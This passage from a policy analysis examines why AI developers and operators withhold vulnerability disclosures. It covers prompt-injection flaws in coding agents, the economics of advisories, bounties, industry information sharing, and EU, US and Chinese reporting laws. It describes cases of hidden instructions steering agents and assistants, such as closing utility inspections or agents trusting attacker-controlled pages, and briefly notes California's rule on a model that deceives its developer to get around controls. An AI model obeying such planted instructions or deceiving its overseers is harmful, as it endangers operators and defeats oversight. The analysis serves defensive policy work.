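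### The August findings

Elad Meged, a researcher at Novee Security, found similar flaws in Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex, and presented them at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged tested each agent in its developer's own project with the default settings. The developers therefore couldn't blame the flaws on a customer's configuration.

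Anthropic published much more this time. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists the affected versions of Claude Code, from 0.2.54 up to but not including 2.1.163. The record came out on 23 June, about a month before Meged went public. According to the advisory, which GitLab reproduces, customers with automatic updates already had the fix and everyone else should update. A list of affected versions and advice on updating could also have helped teams with an old copy of Anthropic's review tool in April.

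Anthropic rated the April flaw 9.4, while the flaw with the identifier scored only 6.0, or medium, so severity doesn't explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that the medium flaw was a simple mistake with a straightforward fix. Claude Code had approved an entire website in advance, including pages an attacker could control. The April flaw was in a tool that Anthropic said it had not designed to withstand this kind of attack. Meged found three flaws in Claude Code, each after Anthropic had fixed the previous one, and the CVE record covers only the last.

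A CVE identifier can help customers the developer doesn't know about. The software company Red Hat sells a programming environment that includes Claude Code. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* lists the included version as 2.1.138, which has the flaw. Red Hat had deferred the repair and offered no mitigation, but a bank using the product could learn from the entry that it was affected and decide whether to keep the agent away from untrusted text.

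The other two developers responded differently. According to *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026), Google scored its flaw 10.0, the maximum, and changed what the tool trusts when it runs unattended. Underhill mentions a CVE identifier only for Anthropic's flaw. OpenAI separated the stages of its own workflow and documented the file that had carried the attack as an untrusted input, in effect treating the problem as part of the design that customers must allow for. Meged's team warned that organisations with similar workflows might still be vulnerable.

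### Quick repairs and slow notice

In January 2026, RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, told Anthropic that a stranger could take over public projects that used another of Anthropic's GitHub tools. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic fixed the main flaw within four days and continued to strengthen the tool through the spring. The details became public in June.

Some of that delay was reasonable, because early publication would have helped attackers while Anthropic was still blocking related attacks. But a project that had pinned the January version could have stayed exposed for about five months. A short notice in January telling customers to update, without giving details, would have had little downside for Anthropic.

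Google left two flaws in its coding tool Antigravity unfixed. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google accepted both as valid but lowered their severity because they were hard to exploit. In the same research, the security company Pillar found a flaw in the competing tool Cursor, and that flaw now has a CVE identifier and a patch.

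The closest thing to a count comes from slides shown at Black Hat Asia (2026), which list command injection flaws that researchers had reported in coding agents. Two of the four flaws in Claude Code had received CVE identifiers, but none of the 11 across Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI, Amazon's Kiro and Microsoft's VS Code Copilot had.

These cases don't show how often developers stay silent. They are public because a finder chose to publish, and a flaw that nobody discloses leaves no public record. Estimating a rate would require a list of every flaw that developers had confirmed, including those their own staff found. A missing CVE identifier doesn't prove silence, since a developer may have emailed its customers or mentioned the fix in its release notes.

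Coding agents may also be unusual because researchers can install them, examine them closely and collect bounties for what they find. Outsiders have much less access to a hospital's advice system, so developers could stay silent about flaws in such systems more often or less often.

### What an advisory is worth, and to whom

In an invented example, a company sells an AI assistant to 10,000 customers. It has repaired a flaw in the newest version, but 20 percent of its customers, or 2,000, still run an old one. Each of these has a 1 percent chance of suffering an attack that would cost it $500,000. Their expected losses are

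2,000 × 0.01 × $500,000 = $10 million.

An advisory would persuade 1,200 of the 2,000 to update, which would prevent 60 percent of the losses, or $6 million. It would cost the company $1 million: $200,000 for the time of engineers, lawyers and support staff, and $800,000 in profit on sales lost to competitors. Publishing is clearly worthwhile for the company and its customers together.

But the company bears only part of its customers' losses. Suppose its share is 5 percent, through refunds, settlements and customers who leave after an attack. The advisory then saves the company 5 percent of $6 million, or $300,000, and costs it $1 million, so it stays silent. If the company's share of the losses is s, publishing pays when

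s × $6 million > $1 million, or s > 1/6, about 17 percent.

A manager can decide to withhold or delay the advisory, without any dishonesty, by comparing two figures in the company's own budget. Neither figure includes the $5.7 million that the advisory would save the customers.

The manager may also underestimate the danger. If customers report only one attack in five, the risk will appear to be 0.2 percent instead of 1 percent, and the advisory will seem to prevent $1.2 million in losses instead of $6 million. Even a company that bore all its customers' losses would then see little reason to publish.

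### Which reasons also serve users

Staying silent about the flaw to avoid the $800,000 in lost sales serves only the company, because a customer who would change suppliers over the flaw is better off knowing about it.

A developer that publishes flaws can also get a worse reputation than one that doesn't. Of the six products compared from the Black Hat slides, only Anthropic's Claude Code had any CVE identifiers, so a hospital that judged products by their number of published flaws would rate it lowest. A developer can instead try to build a reputation for openness, and Anthropic may be doing so. SecurityWeek reports that the company has hired Lindsey Cerkovnik, previously CISA's vulnerability response chief, to head vulnerability disclosure.

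Withholding an advisory for fear of lawsuits also mostly serves the developer. An advisory gives customers evidence that the developer knew of the flaw. If the developer says nothing, a customer who loses money may never learn whom to sue.

Fear of copycats is sometimes a good reason to wait. In the example, 800 customers ignore the advisory, and attackers who read it may go looking for them. If publication raises their risk of an attack from 1 percent to p, the losses that remain are

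800 × p × $500,000 = $400 million × p.

At 1 percent, this comes to $4 million. At 2.5 percent it reaches $10 million, the amount the customers would have lost with no advisory. Publication therefore helps customers as a whole only if it multiplies the risk to those who don't update by less than 2.5. A developer can make a net benefit more likely by waiting a few weeks while automatic updates spread, and by leaving technical details out of the advisory.

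That argument weakens once the developer releases a patch, because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch. If the developer patches the flaw without disclosing it, a skilled attacker can learn of it while a hospital that needs the update remains unaware. After a finder has published the details, the developer's silence protects only the developer.

Developers have a better excuse for withholding or delaying an advisory when they host the service, because a central repair reaches every customer. If customers have nothing left to do, an advisory takes up their time, which matters to an operator with two technicians, and makes the next advisory easier to ignore.

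But a developer can easily overlook a step that customers need to take themselves. GMO Flatt Security found that a sample configuration Anthropic provided also contained a mistake, which let outsiders take over a project. Anthropic could correct the sample, but not the copies customers had already made. Outsiders also can't inspect a hosted service for silent repairs, so they can't check a developer's judgment that nobody needed a warning.

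Developers and researchers also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Mitchell (2026), in *NCC Group maps security gaps across AI coding agents*, describes a study in which the security company NCC Group tried to separate intended behaviour from vulnerabilities, a distinction that has often been unclear. One dispute is over the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools. ThreatCluster's *AI Vendors Downplay Security Flaws in Popular Tools*, a summary of reporting by The Register, says that a weakness in the protocol's design could affect up to 200,000 servers and that Anthropic declined to change the design because the behaviour was expected.

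A developer's view that a weakness is part of the design is a poor reason to say nothing about it. The developer may be right, and its view may decide whether the weakness gets a CVE identifier. But an operator needs to hear about a dangerous design at least as much as about a bug, because no future update will remove the danger. The water utility needs to know that hidden instructions can make its assistant close inspections, whether the vendor calls them a defect or a limitation.

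### Operators keep quiet too

Developers partly depend on operators to tell them about attacks, but operators have their own reasons to say nothing. A bank whose chatbot leaked account balances may fear the reaction of its customers, its regulator and the press, and its staff may fear being blamed for buying the chatbot. The bank may also be reluctant to complain in public because it could soon need a favour from the vendor, such as urgent help with another fault.

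Even without these fears, most of the benefit of a bank's report goes to other banks. In a 2003 model by Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn, firms that share security information can each reach the same level of security for less money. But each firm would like to receive the others' information and keep its own private. Without rewards for sharing or penalties for silence, firms free-ride and end up with too little security.

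Suppose ten banks use similar chatbots, and each has found a different flaw. Writing up a flaw and getting the lawyers' approval costs a bank $50,000, and the report is worth $20,000 to each of the other nine. If every bank shares, each gains

9 × $20,000 − $50,000 = $130,000.

A bank that stays silent while the others share gains $180,000. Each bank is $50,000 better off staying silent than sharing, whatever the others do, so if each considers only its own finances, no bank shares and they all gain nothing.

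An ISAC can make sharing cheaper by removing the bank's name and rewriting the report for its members. If that cuts the cost to $5,000, the bank is still better off financially if it stays silent, but by so little that habit or professional pride might lead it to share anyway. An ISAC's members also deal with one another for years, and they may stop sharing with a bank that never shares anything itself. Neither influence is likely to affect an operator that hasn't joined an ISAC.

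Developers' silence about vulnerabilities and operators' silence about attacks reinforce each other. When operators don't report attacks, developers underestimate the danger and see less reason to publish. An operator that has never seen an advisory about its AI assistant may attribute a false inspection record to a technician's mistake, and so not report it as an attack.

### Making silence cost more

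The most direct remedy in the invented example is to make the company bear more than one sixth of its customers' losses. At 20 percent, the advisory would save the company $1.2 million and cost it $1 million, so it would publish.

Liability can also make silence more attractive if admitting the flaw gives customers evidence they can use to sue. Suppose the company bears 5 percent of losses if it stays silent and 20 percent if it publishes an advisory. Silence costs it 5 percent of $10 million, or $500,000. Publishing reduces the losses to $4 million, but the company bears 20 percent of that and spends $1 million on the advisory, for a total of $1.8 million. The company's lawyers would be right to advise silence, even though the advisory would protect 1,200 customers.

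A better rule would treat a developer that gives prompt notice more leniently than one that hides a flaw. If the developer's share stays at 5 percent after an advisory, publishing costs it $1.2 million ($200,000 plus $1 million). A developer that stays silent pays more than that once its share of the $10 million exceeds 12 percent.

Liability encourages disclosure only if someone discovers that a company stayed silent about a vulnerability. If half of these cases stay hidden, and the company bears 5 percent of the losses in them, it must bear more than 19 percent in the other half for its average share to exceed 12 percent. Unannounced repairs to hosted models are especially hard to discover, so liability would probably affect the large laboratories less than it would affect companies that sell software for customers to install.

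### Terms in purchase contracts

Customers can use contracts to change who pays for an attack, without waiting for a court or legislature. Software contracts commonly limit what a supplier owes, often to about a year's fees. If a customer pays $10,000 a year and loses $500,000 in an attack, the supplier owes at most 2 percent of the loss under that limit.

A buyer could ask for a higher liability limit that applies only when the supplier knew of a flaw and didn't disclose it. With a limit of $100,000, the supplier would bear 20 percent of a $500,000 loss. If the company in the example bears 20 percent of losses for customers with this clause and 5 percent for those without it, its average share passes 12 percent once about 47 percent of affected customers have the clause, so a few buyers would not be enough to raise it that far.

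The few large buyers that can demand notice from a company might protect only themselves. The company could satisfy them with a private email, which is much cheaper than a public advisory and unlikely to put off new customers. A water utility, which probably accepted the vendor's standard terms, would still hear nothing. Large buyers can prevent this by asking for a public advisory as well as a private notice, and so could a group of utilities that buys together.

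For an AI product, the useful terms would be fairly specific:

- notice within a fixed number of days after the supplier confirms a flaw, even if it has already repaired the flaw on its own servers;
- the affected versions or dates, the function to switch off, and the records to check for earlier damage;
- an obligation on the supplier to obtain the same notice from the laboratory whose model it uses;
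- permission for the customer to pass the warning to its ISAC, to government agencies and to other customers.

The clause on the laboratory would matter most to the utility, because the vendor that sells the assistant can't pass on a warning it never received. It may also be the hardest to get, because a small vendor has little more bargaining power with a large laboratory than the utility has with the vendor.

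A customer who has promised not to disclose a product's faults may need the supplier's permission to share them, because the 2015 Act may not override that promise. An honest supplier loses very little by giving permission.

### Bounties that let the finder publish

A bounty pays a finder to report a flaw to the developer, but it doesn't pay the developer to tell anyone else. The three bounties in the April case totaled $1,937. In the invented example, the company is $700,000 better off if it stays silent, so it could offer a finder far more than an ordinary bounty for a promise never to publish. Both would profit at the expense of the 2,000 customers on the old version. The possibility of such deals is a strong argument for CISA's advice against nondisclosure agreements.

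Different bounty terms could let the finder put pressure on the company to publish. Suppose the terms allow the finder to publish after 90 days, whatever the company does. The company would then lose the $800,000 in sales anyway. Publishing its own advisory would cost only another $200,000 in staff time and would still save it $300,000, so publishing would be cheaper than withholding.

Publishing a flaw does not always lead to an advisory. In the April case, Guan published in detail and the press covered it widely, but the later check still found no advisory. A developer that regards a flaw as expected behaviour may not think it owes customers a notice, however much others write about it. News coverage also reaches a different audience from an advisory, which customers' scanners can read. A bounty programme could address both problems by promising an advisory for every flaw it pays for above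 a certain severity. A developer that rated a flaw critical and paid the finder would then have to tell its customers about it.

Competitors sometimes publish flaws in a developer's products without any bounty. Microsoft found a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub tool and described it publicly in June 2026, after Anthropic had fixed it (Microsoft, 2026). A competitor has the skill to find such flaws and can gain from publicizing them. It may also exaggerate them, so customers are better served when the developer publishes its own account at the same time.

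### Sharing among developers

Developers might have reason to disclose their flaws even to competitors. In a 2005 model of two competing firms by Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose, sharing security information makes customers more willing to buy from both firms and eases the pressure on the firms to cut prices. A firm can therefore profit from making its competitor safer. The gain is greater when customers see the two products as close substitutes, and large firms gain more than small ones.

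In the model, sharing also encourages each firm to spend more on security, whereas in Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's analysis firms are tempted to rely on one another's spending. Which account fits better probably depends on whether the laboratories share the flaw. If the same hidden sentence can manipulate every laboratory's model, a publicised attack on one could deter a hospital from using any of them, so the laboratories have a common interest in a repair. If only one laboratory has the flaw, telling the others gives their sales staff something to use against it. Customers also have some reason to be wary of the economic model's favourable results, since part of the firms' gain comes from weaker price competition.

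The largest American laboratories have an arrangement of this kind through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks and data poisoning as examples of what the agreement covers, and AI vulnerabilities like these often fit badly into the CVE system.

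The arrangement is voluntary, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's own *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this has helped them make their models safer. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) also called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing, which suggests that its members still withhold some information.

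Operators benefit from the agreement indirectly. If one laboratory learns of a hidden sentence from another and makes its hosted model more resistant, a bank's chatbot may become safer without the bank doing anything. But the agreement doesn't require member firms to warn their customers. In the invented example, it wouldn't help the 2,000 customers on the old version, because the company already has a repair and those customers still don't know they need it.

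Members could use the Forum to reduce the cost of advisories by publishing them jointly. If several members disclosed the same flaw on the same day, customers would have less reason to switch between them. Most of the $800,000 in lost sales might disappear, and each company would then publish because it would face about $200,000 in costs against $300,000 in savings. A bank with products from two laboratories would also learn from a joint advisory that the same attack works on both. The small company that sells the water utility's assistant is not a member of the Forum, but it could read the advisory as soon as it came out.

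## Mandatory reporting and whether it reaches operators

Developers and operators often gain by staying silent, so some legislatures have made reporting mandatory. For each law, an operator needs to know what triggers a report, who must file it and how soon, whether the law covers an AI vulnerability that nobody has exploited yet, and whether anyone must then tell operators.

None of these laws distinguishes between flaws by how they were found, so where they cover flaws in ordinary software, they also cover those that AI discovers. They cover flaws in AI systems less consistently, because coverage depends on how each law defines a product or an incident.

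### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents. They submit these reports through one online platform to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

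ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a flaw as actively exploited only when there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited" it without the system owner's permission. This excludes cases where a researcher fools a demonstration copy of the water utility's assistant, or an AI model finds the file-name flaw in the hospitals' file-transfer program. Anyone may report such flaws voluntarily, but a CSIRT may handle compulsory reports first.

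Unlike most reporting laws, the Act also requires the manufacturer to warn affected users, and all users where appropriate, about the exploited flaw and any steps they can take. If the manufacturer fails to do so in time, the CSIRT may warn them instead. But the Act sets no deadline in hours for this warning. ENISA's form also makes the field for users' steps optional at 24 hours and compulsory only at 72, so the authorities could know for two days that attackers are exploiting a hospital's software before they learn what the hospital should do.

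Many AI products may be exempt from these duties because customers use them over the internet. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises guidance that the European Commission adopted in July, under which software that runs remotely "regularly falls outside the scope". An assistant the utility opens in a web browser would probably be exempt. If the vendor supplied a program to install, the Act would cover the program and any remote processing the vendor had designed for it, but it might not cover the laboratory's model, since the vendor did not design it. The Act much more clearly covers coding agents that customers install.

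The duties cover old products, including ones the manufacturer no longer supports. But Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that they are limited to what the manufacturer knows, and that it need not search its past products for flaws. A company that never investigates odd behaviour in its chatbot will therefore have less to report than one that does.

From December 2027, the Act will apply to some flaws before anyone exploits them. Once a manufacturer has released a security update, it must publish a description of the flaw, a list of affected products and advice for users, though it may wait until users have had a chance to install the update. This would outlaw most silent fixes in products the Act covers. It would help less with prompt injection, because there may never be an update that counts as a fix.

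### Incidents under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has two incident-reporting duties, and both are triggered by incidents rather than vulnerabilities. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. A serious incident, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, is a malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to harms including death, serious damage to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers have between two and 15 days to report, depending on the harm, according to Jones Walker.

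That page gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, but the article has little to apply to until the rules for high-risk systems take effect, and the EU has postponed those. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules. Systems already on the market by then get a grace period and may stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly.

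The European Commission says in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) that the reports should help "detect risks early". Because a report follows an incident, it can give early warning only to operators not yet affected. The provider reports to a national authority, which must notify the Commission, but Article 73 does not require either of them to warn other operators.

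Another article of the Act may help operators more. If a provider has reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements, it must correct, disable or withdraw the system and, where applicable, inform the organisations using it. The Act requires such systems to resist outsiders who try to exploit their vulnerabilities. A confirmed flaw could therefore lead to a warning before any attack, if the provider accepts that the flaw puts its system in breach.

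The other duty to report incidents applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. Since 2 August 2025, they have had to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Omnibus did not change that date. A voluntary code of practice sets more specific deadlines, such as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model. Neither the Act nor the code requires a developer to report that its model obeys hidden instructions if no incident has occurred.

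### CIRCIA and its unfinished rule

In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which will require operators to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

More than four years later, the duty has not begun. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for finishing it. The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The review can take up to 90 days, until 30 December. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA.

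*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) describes four reporting triggers in the proposal: a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability; a serious effect on safety; significant disruption of operations; and a significant compromise through a third party. A bank would probably have to report if its chatbot had given a stranger 3,000 customers' balances, but it would not have to if it only knew that the chatbot could do this.

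The proposal covers any organisation in a critical sector that is too large to count as a small business, plus smaller ones that meet criteria for their sector. It includes drinking water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, so it would cover the utility, which serves a town of 60,000. The final rule may differ, since many of the speakers at CISA's town halls in June wanted a narrower definition.

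Under the statute, CISA must pass each report to the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours. If a report involves a continuing threat or a security vulnerability, CISA must also look for threat indicators that it can anonymize and share with "appropriate stakeholders", along with defensive measures. This second duty has no deadline, and CISA decides who the stakeholders are.

### California and New York

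California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The term covers death or injury that follows the theft of a model or the loss of control over one, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Even if nobody is hurt, it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

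New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it largely follows California's definitions, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

Ordinary AI vulnerabilities fall far below these thresholds. Two missed pump inspections do not count as a catastrophe, and the small company that sells the assistant has not trained a frontier model. California's office may send reports to other state bodies and the federal government, and it will publish an anonymised annual summary, but it has no duty to warn a hospital or a utility.

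### China's 2021 rules

China's *Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, in force since 1 September 2021, require a company that learns of a vulnerability in its product to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, even if no attack has occurred. The rules cover hardware and software, with no exception for flaws found by a foreign AI model. They do not mention AI models. The hidden instruction that changes maintenance records would probably count as a vulnerability, but a jailbreak that only produces bad advice might not.

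If users need to take measures such as installing an update, the company must also promptly notify those who may be affected. "Users" expressly includes other manufacturers further down the supply chain. If the fault lies in a component, the company must immediately notify its supplier. A Chinese laboratory that learned of a weakness in its model would therefore have to warn the small company that had built an assistant on it, and that company would have to warn its customers.

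The rules also normally bar researchers from publishing a flaw before the manufacturer offers a fix, and they prohibit researchers from giving unpublished details to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai who found the flaw in the utility's assistant could tell the American vendor but not CISA, WaterISAC or the utility.

### The laws compared

| Law and starting date | What triggers a report | Who reports, and how soon | Known but unexploited AI vulnerability? | Must anyone tell operators? |
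|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, 11 September 2026 | An exploited flaw or a severe incident | Manufacturer: 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | No, voluntary only | Yes, the manufacturer, with no fixed deadline |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Serious harm or disruption | Provider: 2 to 15 days | No | Not under the incident duty; sometimes under the duty to correct faults |
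| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk, 2 August 2025 | A serious incident | Developer: without undue delay | No | No |
| US CIRCIA, final rule pending in November 2026 | A serious cyber incident or a ransom payment | Operator: 72 hours, or 24 for a payment | No | CISA must look for information to share, with no deadline |
| California SB 53, 1 January 2026 | Catastrophic harm, certain injuries, or dangerous deception by a model | Frontier developer: 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | No | No |
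| New York RAISE Act, 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Frontier developer: 72 hours | No | No |
| China's 2021 rules, 1 September 2021 | Any vulnerability in the company's product | Manufacturer: 2 days | Probably, if it affects security | Yes, if users need to act |

Apart from China's, these laws mostly require reports only after an attack or harm, with small exceptions. California and New York count some deception that has harmed nobody, and a "severe" incident under the Cyber Resilience Act includes one that is capable of damaging a product's security. An unexploited weakness in a product does not qualify, but a break-in at a vendor's update server might, even if the attacker was caught before sending anything out.

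Requiring reports only for exploited flaws keeps the number of reports manageable. NIST processed nearly 42,000 vulnerability records in 2025, while CISA added about 245 flaws to its catalogue of exploited ones. Regulators who demanded a report on every flaw would spend most of their time on flaws that no attacker ever used.

But exploitation is a poor trigger for reporting AI vulnerabilities in particular, because attacks on AI systems are hard to recognise. A stolen password may show up in a login record, but the utility could easily mistake a false inspection record for a technician's error, and the reporting deadline doesn't start until someone recognises the attack.

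As well as requiring manufacturers to report to regulators, the EU and China require them to warn their users directly, which is quicker than having an agency do it. Elsewhere, an official usually decides whether the warning goes any further. The Cyber Resilience Act gives companies 24 hours to tell the authorities, and CIRCIA gives CISA 24 hours to tell other agencies, but none of these laws gives operators the right to a warning within a set number of hours or days.

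### Whether a duty overcomes silence

Voluntary reporting leaves large gaps. In 2022 the FBI secretly broke into the servers of Hive, a ransomware gang, and could compare the gang's list of victims with its own records. Only about 20 percent of the victims had reported to law enforcement. A developer with an unexploited flaw has even less reason to report than these organisations, which had suffered a crime and could have got help.

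A legal duty to report weakens the incentive to stay silent in two ways. First, it adds a penalty for silence. Serious breaches of the Cyber Resilience Act can cost a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Even a one-in-ten chance of a €15 million fine would outweigh the $700,000 that the company in the earlier example gained by staying silent. Second, the duty also applies to competitors, so a vendor loses fewer sales by admitting a flaw.

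According to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026), a company that has to report a flaw to EU regulators may also come under more pressure to fix it and to tell other governments, customers and information-sharing networks. An American bank could therefore benefit from a European rule, because a vendor that has written a warning for its European customers has little reason to withhold it from American ones.

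The best evidence that compulsory notice helps comes from research on data breaches. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti studied American state laws that make companies tell people when their personal data has leaked. In 2011 they estimated that the laws had reduced identity theft from such leaks by 6.1 percent on average. This modest effect came from laws that, like the Cyber Resilience Act but unlike California's SB 53, send the notice to the people at risk.

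The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties had been in force for less than three months by early December 2026, too short a time to judge them. The Act's reporting platform is working; ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page lists an upgrade on 4 November. A useful test will be how many users received a warning and how soon after the first report.

### Government stores of reported flaws

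Critics object most strongly that reports could be misused or stolen after they are filed. In October 2023, more than 50 security specialists signed an open letter against the draft Cyber Resilience Act. They warned that dozens of government agencies would gain access to a live list of unpatched flaws, which spies could exploit and criminals could steal. They asked for a ban on using the reports for surveillance or attack, but the Act's articles on reporting do not include one.

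The Commission has since acknowledged the danger of leaks. Normally, the CSIRT that receives a report must share it without delay with its counterparts in every EU country where the product is on sale. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) lets the CSIRT wait in some cases if the risk of sharing outweighs the benefit. For example, it may wait if a fix is due within 72 hours, if it has good reason to doubt that another country's team can keep the report confidential, or if the report contains enough information to build an attack.

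That last ground would apply to almost any report of prompt injection, because describing the trick gives an attacker most of what they need. The delay would have to end once the manufacturer offered an effective mitigation, and guidance to users counts as one under the regulation. A notice telling customers to switch off automatic closing could be enough to end the delay. The delay applies only to sharing among the authorities, so the manufacturer must still warn its users.

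How much a thief could steal depends on what the law collects. The average number of unrepaired flaws in a store is the number arriving per day multiplied by the days each one takes to repair. If 250 exploited flaws arrive each year and repairs take 30 days, the store holds about

250 × 30/365 ≈ 21 unrepaired flaws.

If a government collected every flaw, at 42,000 a year, and repairs took 90 days, it would hold more than 10,000 unrepaired flaws at any time. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the EU's narrower reporting trigger makes a safer store. That store holds fewer flaws, and at least one attacker already knows about each of them. This protection is weaker for AI vulnerabilities because some have no complete repair, and the details of a working jailbreak could stay useful to a thief for years.

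Hackers sometimes attack government systems that hold operators' security information. In January 2024 they broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' assessments of their own security weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but warned the plants that their data might have been taken. Fein and colleagues report that participants at the 2026 town halls feared hackers could also get at CIRCIA reports, which could bring together details of operators' systems, controls and unrepaired vulnerabilities. CISA responded that it was open to suggestions for collecting less.

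The evidence that a state may use such reports for its own attacks comes mainly from China. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traced where reports go after they reach the ministry. The ministry shares them with the national emergency response centre, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and a contractor with links to the military. This shows that these partners have access to the reports, but not that they use them in attacks. In 2022, Microsoft suggested that a rise in Chinese state hackers' use of previously unknown flaws probably reflected the rules' first full year. The timing fits, but the hackers may also have become more skilled or more willing to take risks.

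Chinese officials have shown that they want to hear about flaws early. In November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging tool built into much of the world's software, and told the foundation that maintains the tool. The next month the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because it had not told the ministry promptly. The two-day rule may not have applied to Alibaba Cloud, which did not make the tool, but other Chinese companies probably still concluded that they should report flaws to the ministry quickly.

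Mandatory reporting can also reduce the warnings that firms give one another. Microsoft shares details of upcoming patches with selected security companies so they can prepare defences. In August 2025, after attacks on its SharePoint software raised suspicions of a leak, it stopped sending sample attack code to companies in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government. Those companies' customers may now get protection later than customers elsewhere.

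American agencies face a similar temptation, which the Vulnerabilities Equities Process is supposed to restrain. But no American law considered here requires a company to report an unexploited flaw to the government.

### Too many reports and too many rules

Firms may be penalized for failing to report, but reporting too much takes only some staff time, so their lawyers will tend to report doubtful cases. The EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, gave British companies 72 hours to report certain data leaks. By that September, the regulator was receiving about 500 calls a week, and roughly a third of the callers had nothing they needed to report.

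CIRCIA could produce a similar surplus. With its 2024 proposal, CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, which would file some 210,000 reports by 2033. Spread over eight years, that is about 26,000 a year, or just over 100 every working day. Participants at the town halls warned that the broad definition would send CISA too many reports of little value. The proposal would cover an incident in any of an operator's systems, including those unrelated to supplying water or power.

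A report that seems useless by itself may be useful when combined with others. If three utilities each report an inspection that was marked closed but never carried out, CISA might notice that all three use the same assistant. Mascellino quotes CISA's Chris Butera as saying that such reports let the agency "identify emerging cyber campaigns" and "warn potential targets". CISA needs enough analysts to spot these patterns, and it has lost many of its staff.

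Overlapping rules are a separate burden. If an attack on a chatbot seriously disrupted a large listed bank, the bank might have to notify its banking regulator within 36 hours, CISA within 72 hours once CIRCIA applies, and investors within four business days of deciding that the incident was material. Each notice has its own threshold and form. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies.

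GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) reports complaints that seven industry representatives made to the Government Accountability Office in September 2025. They described duplicated work, small differences between similar rules, and varying deadlines, thresholds and levels of detail that made short reporting deadlines hard to meet. Several said that progress towards consistent rules had been limited. This was a small group with a stake in the rules, and their complaints do not measure the burden. The department's count suggests that the problem is real, though, and Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* reports that a later GAO panel heard the same complaint.

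Some of the representatives also thought an incident-reporting rule could help streamline the others. CIRCIA lets an operator skip its report to CISA if it has already sent substantially similar information to another federal agency on a similar timetable, and that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. But the proposed rule did not name any existing requirement that would qualify. In September the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing ones, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

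At a utility with two technicians, filling out a second agency's form for the same incident takes time away from the response, such as checking the pumps.

### Which law would have warned the water utility

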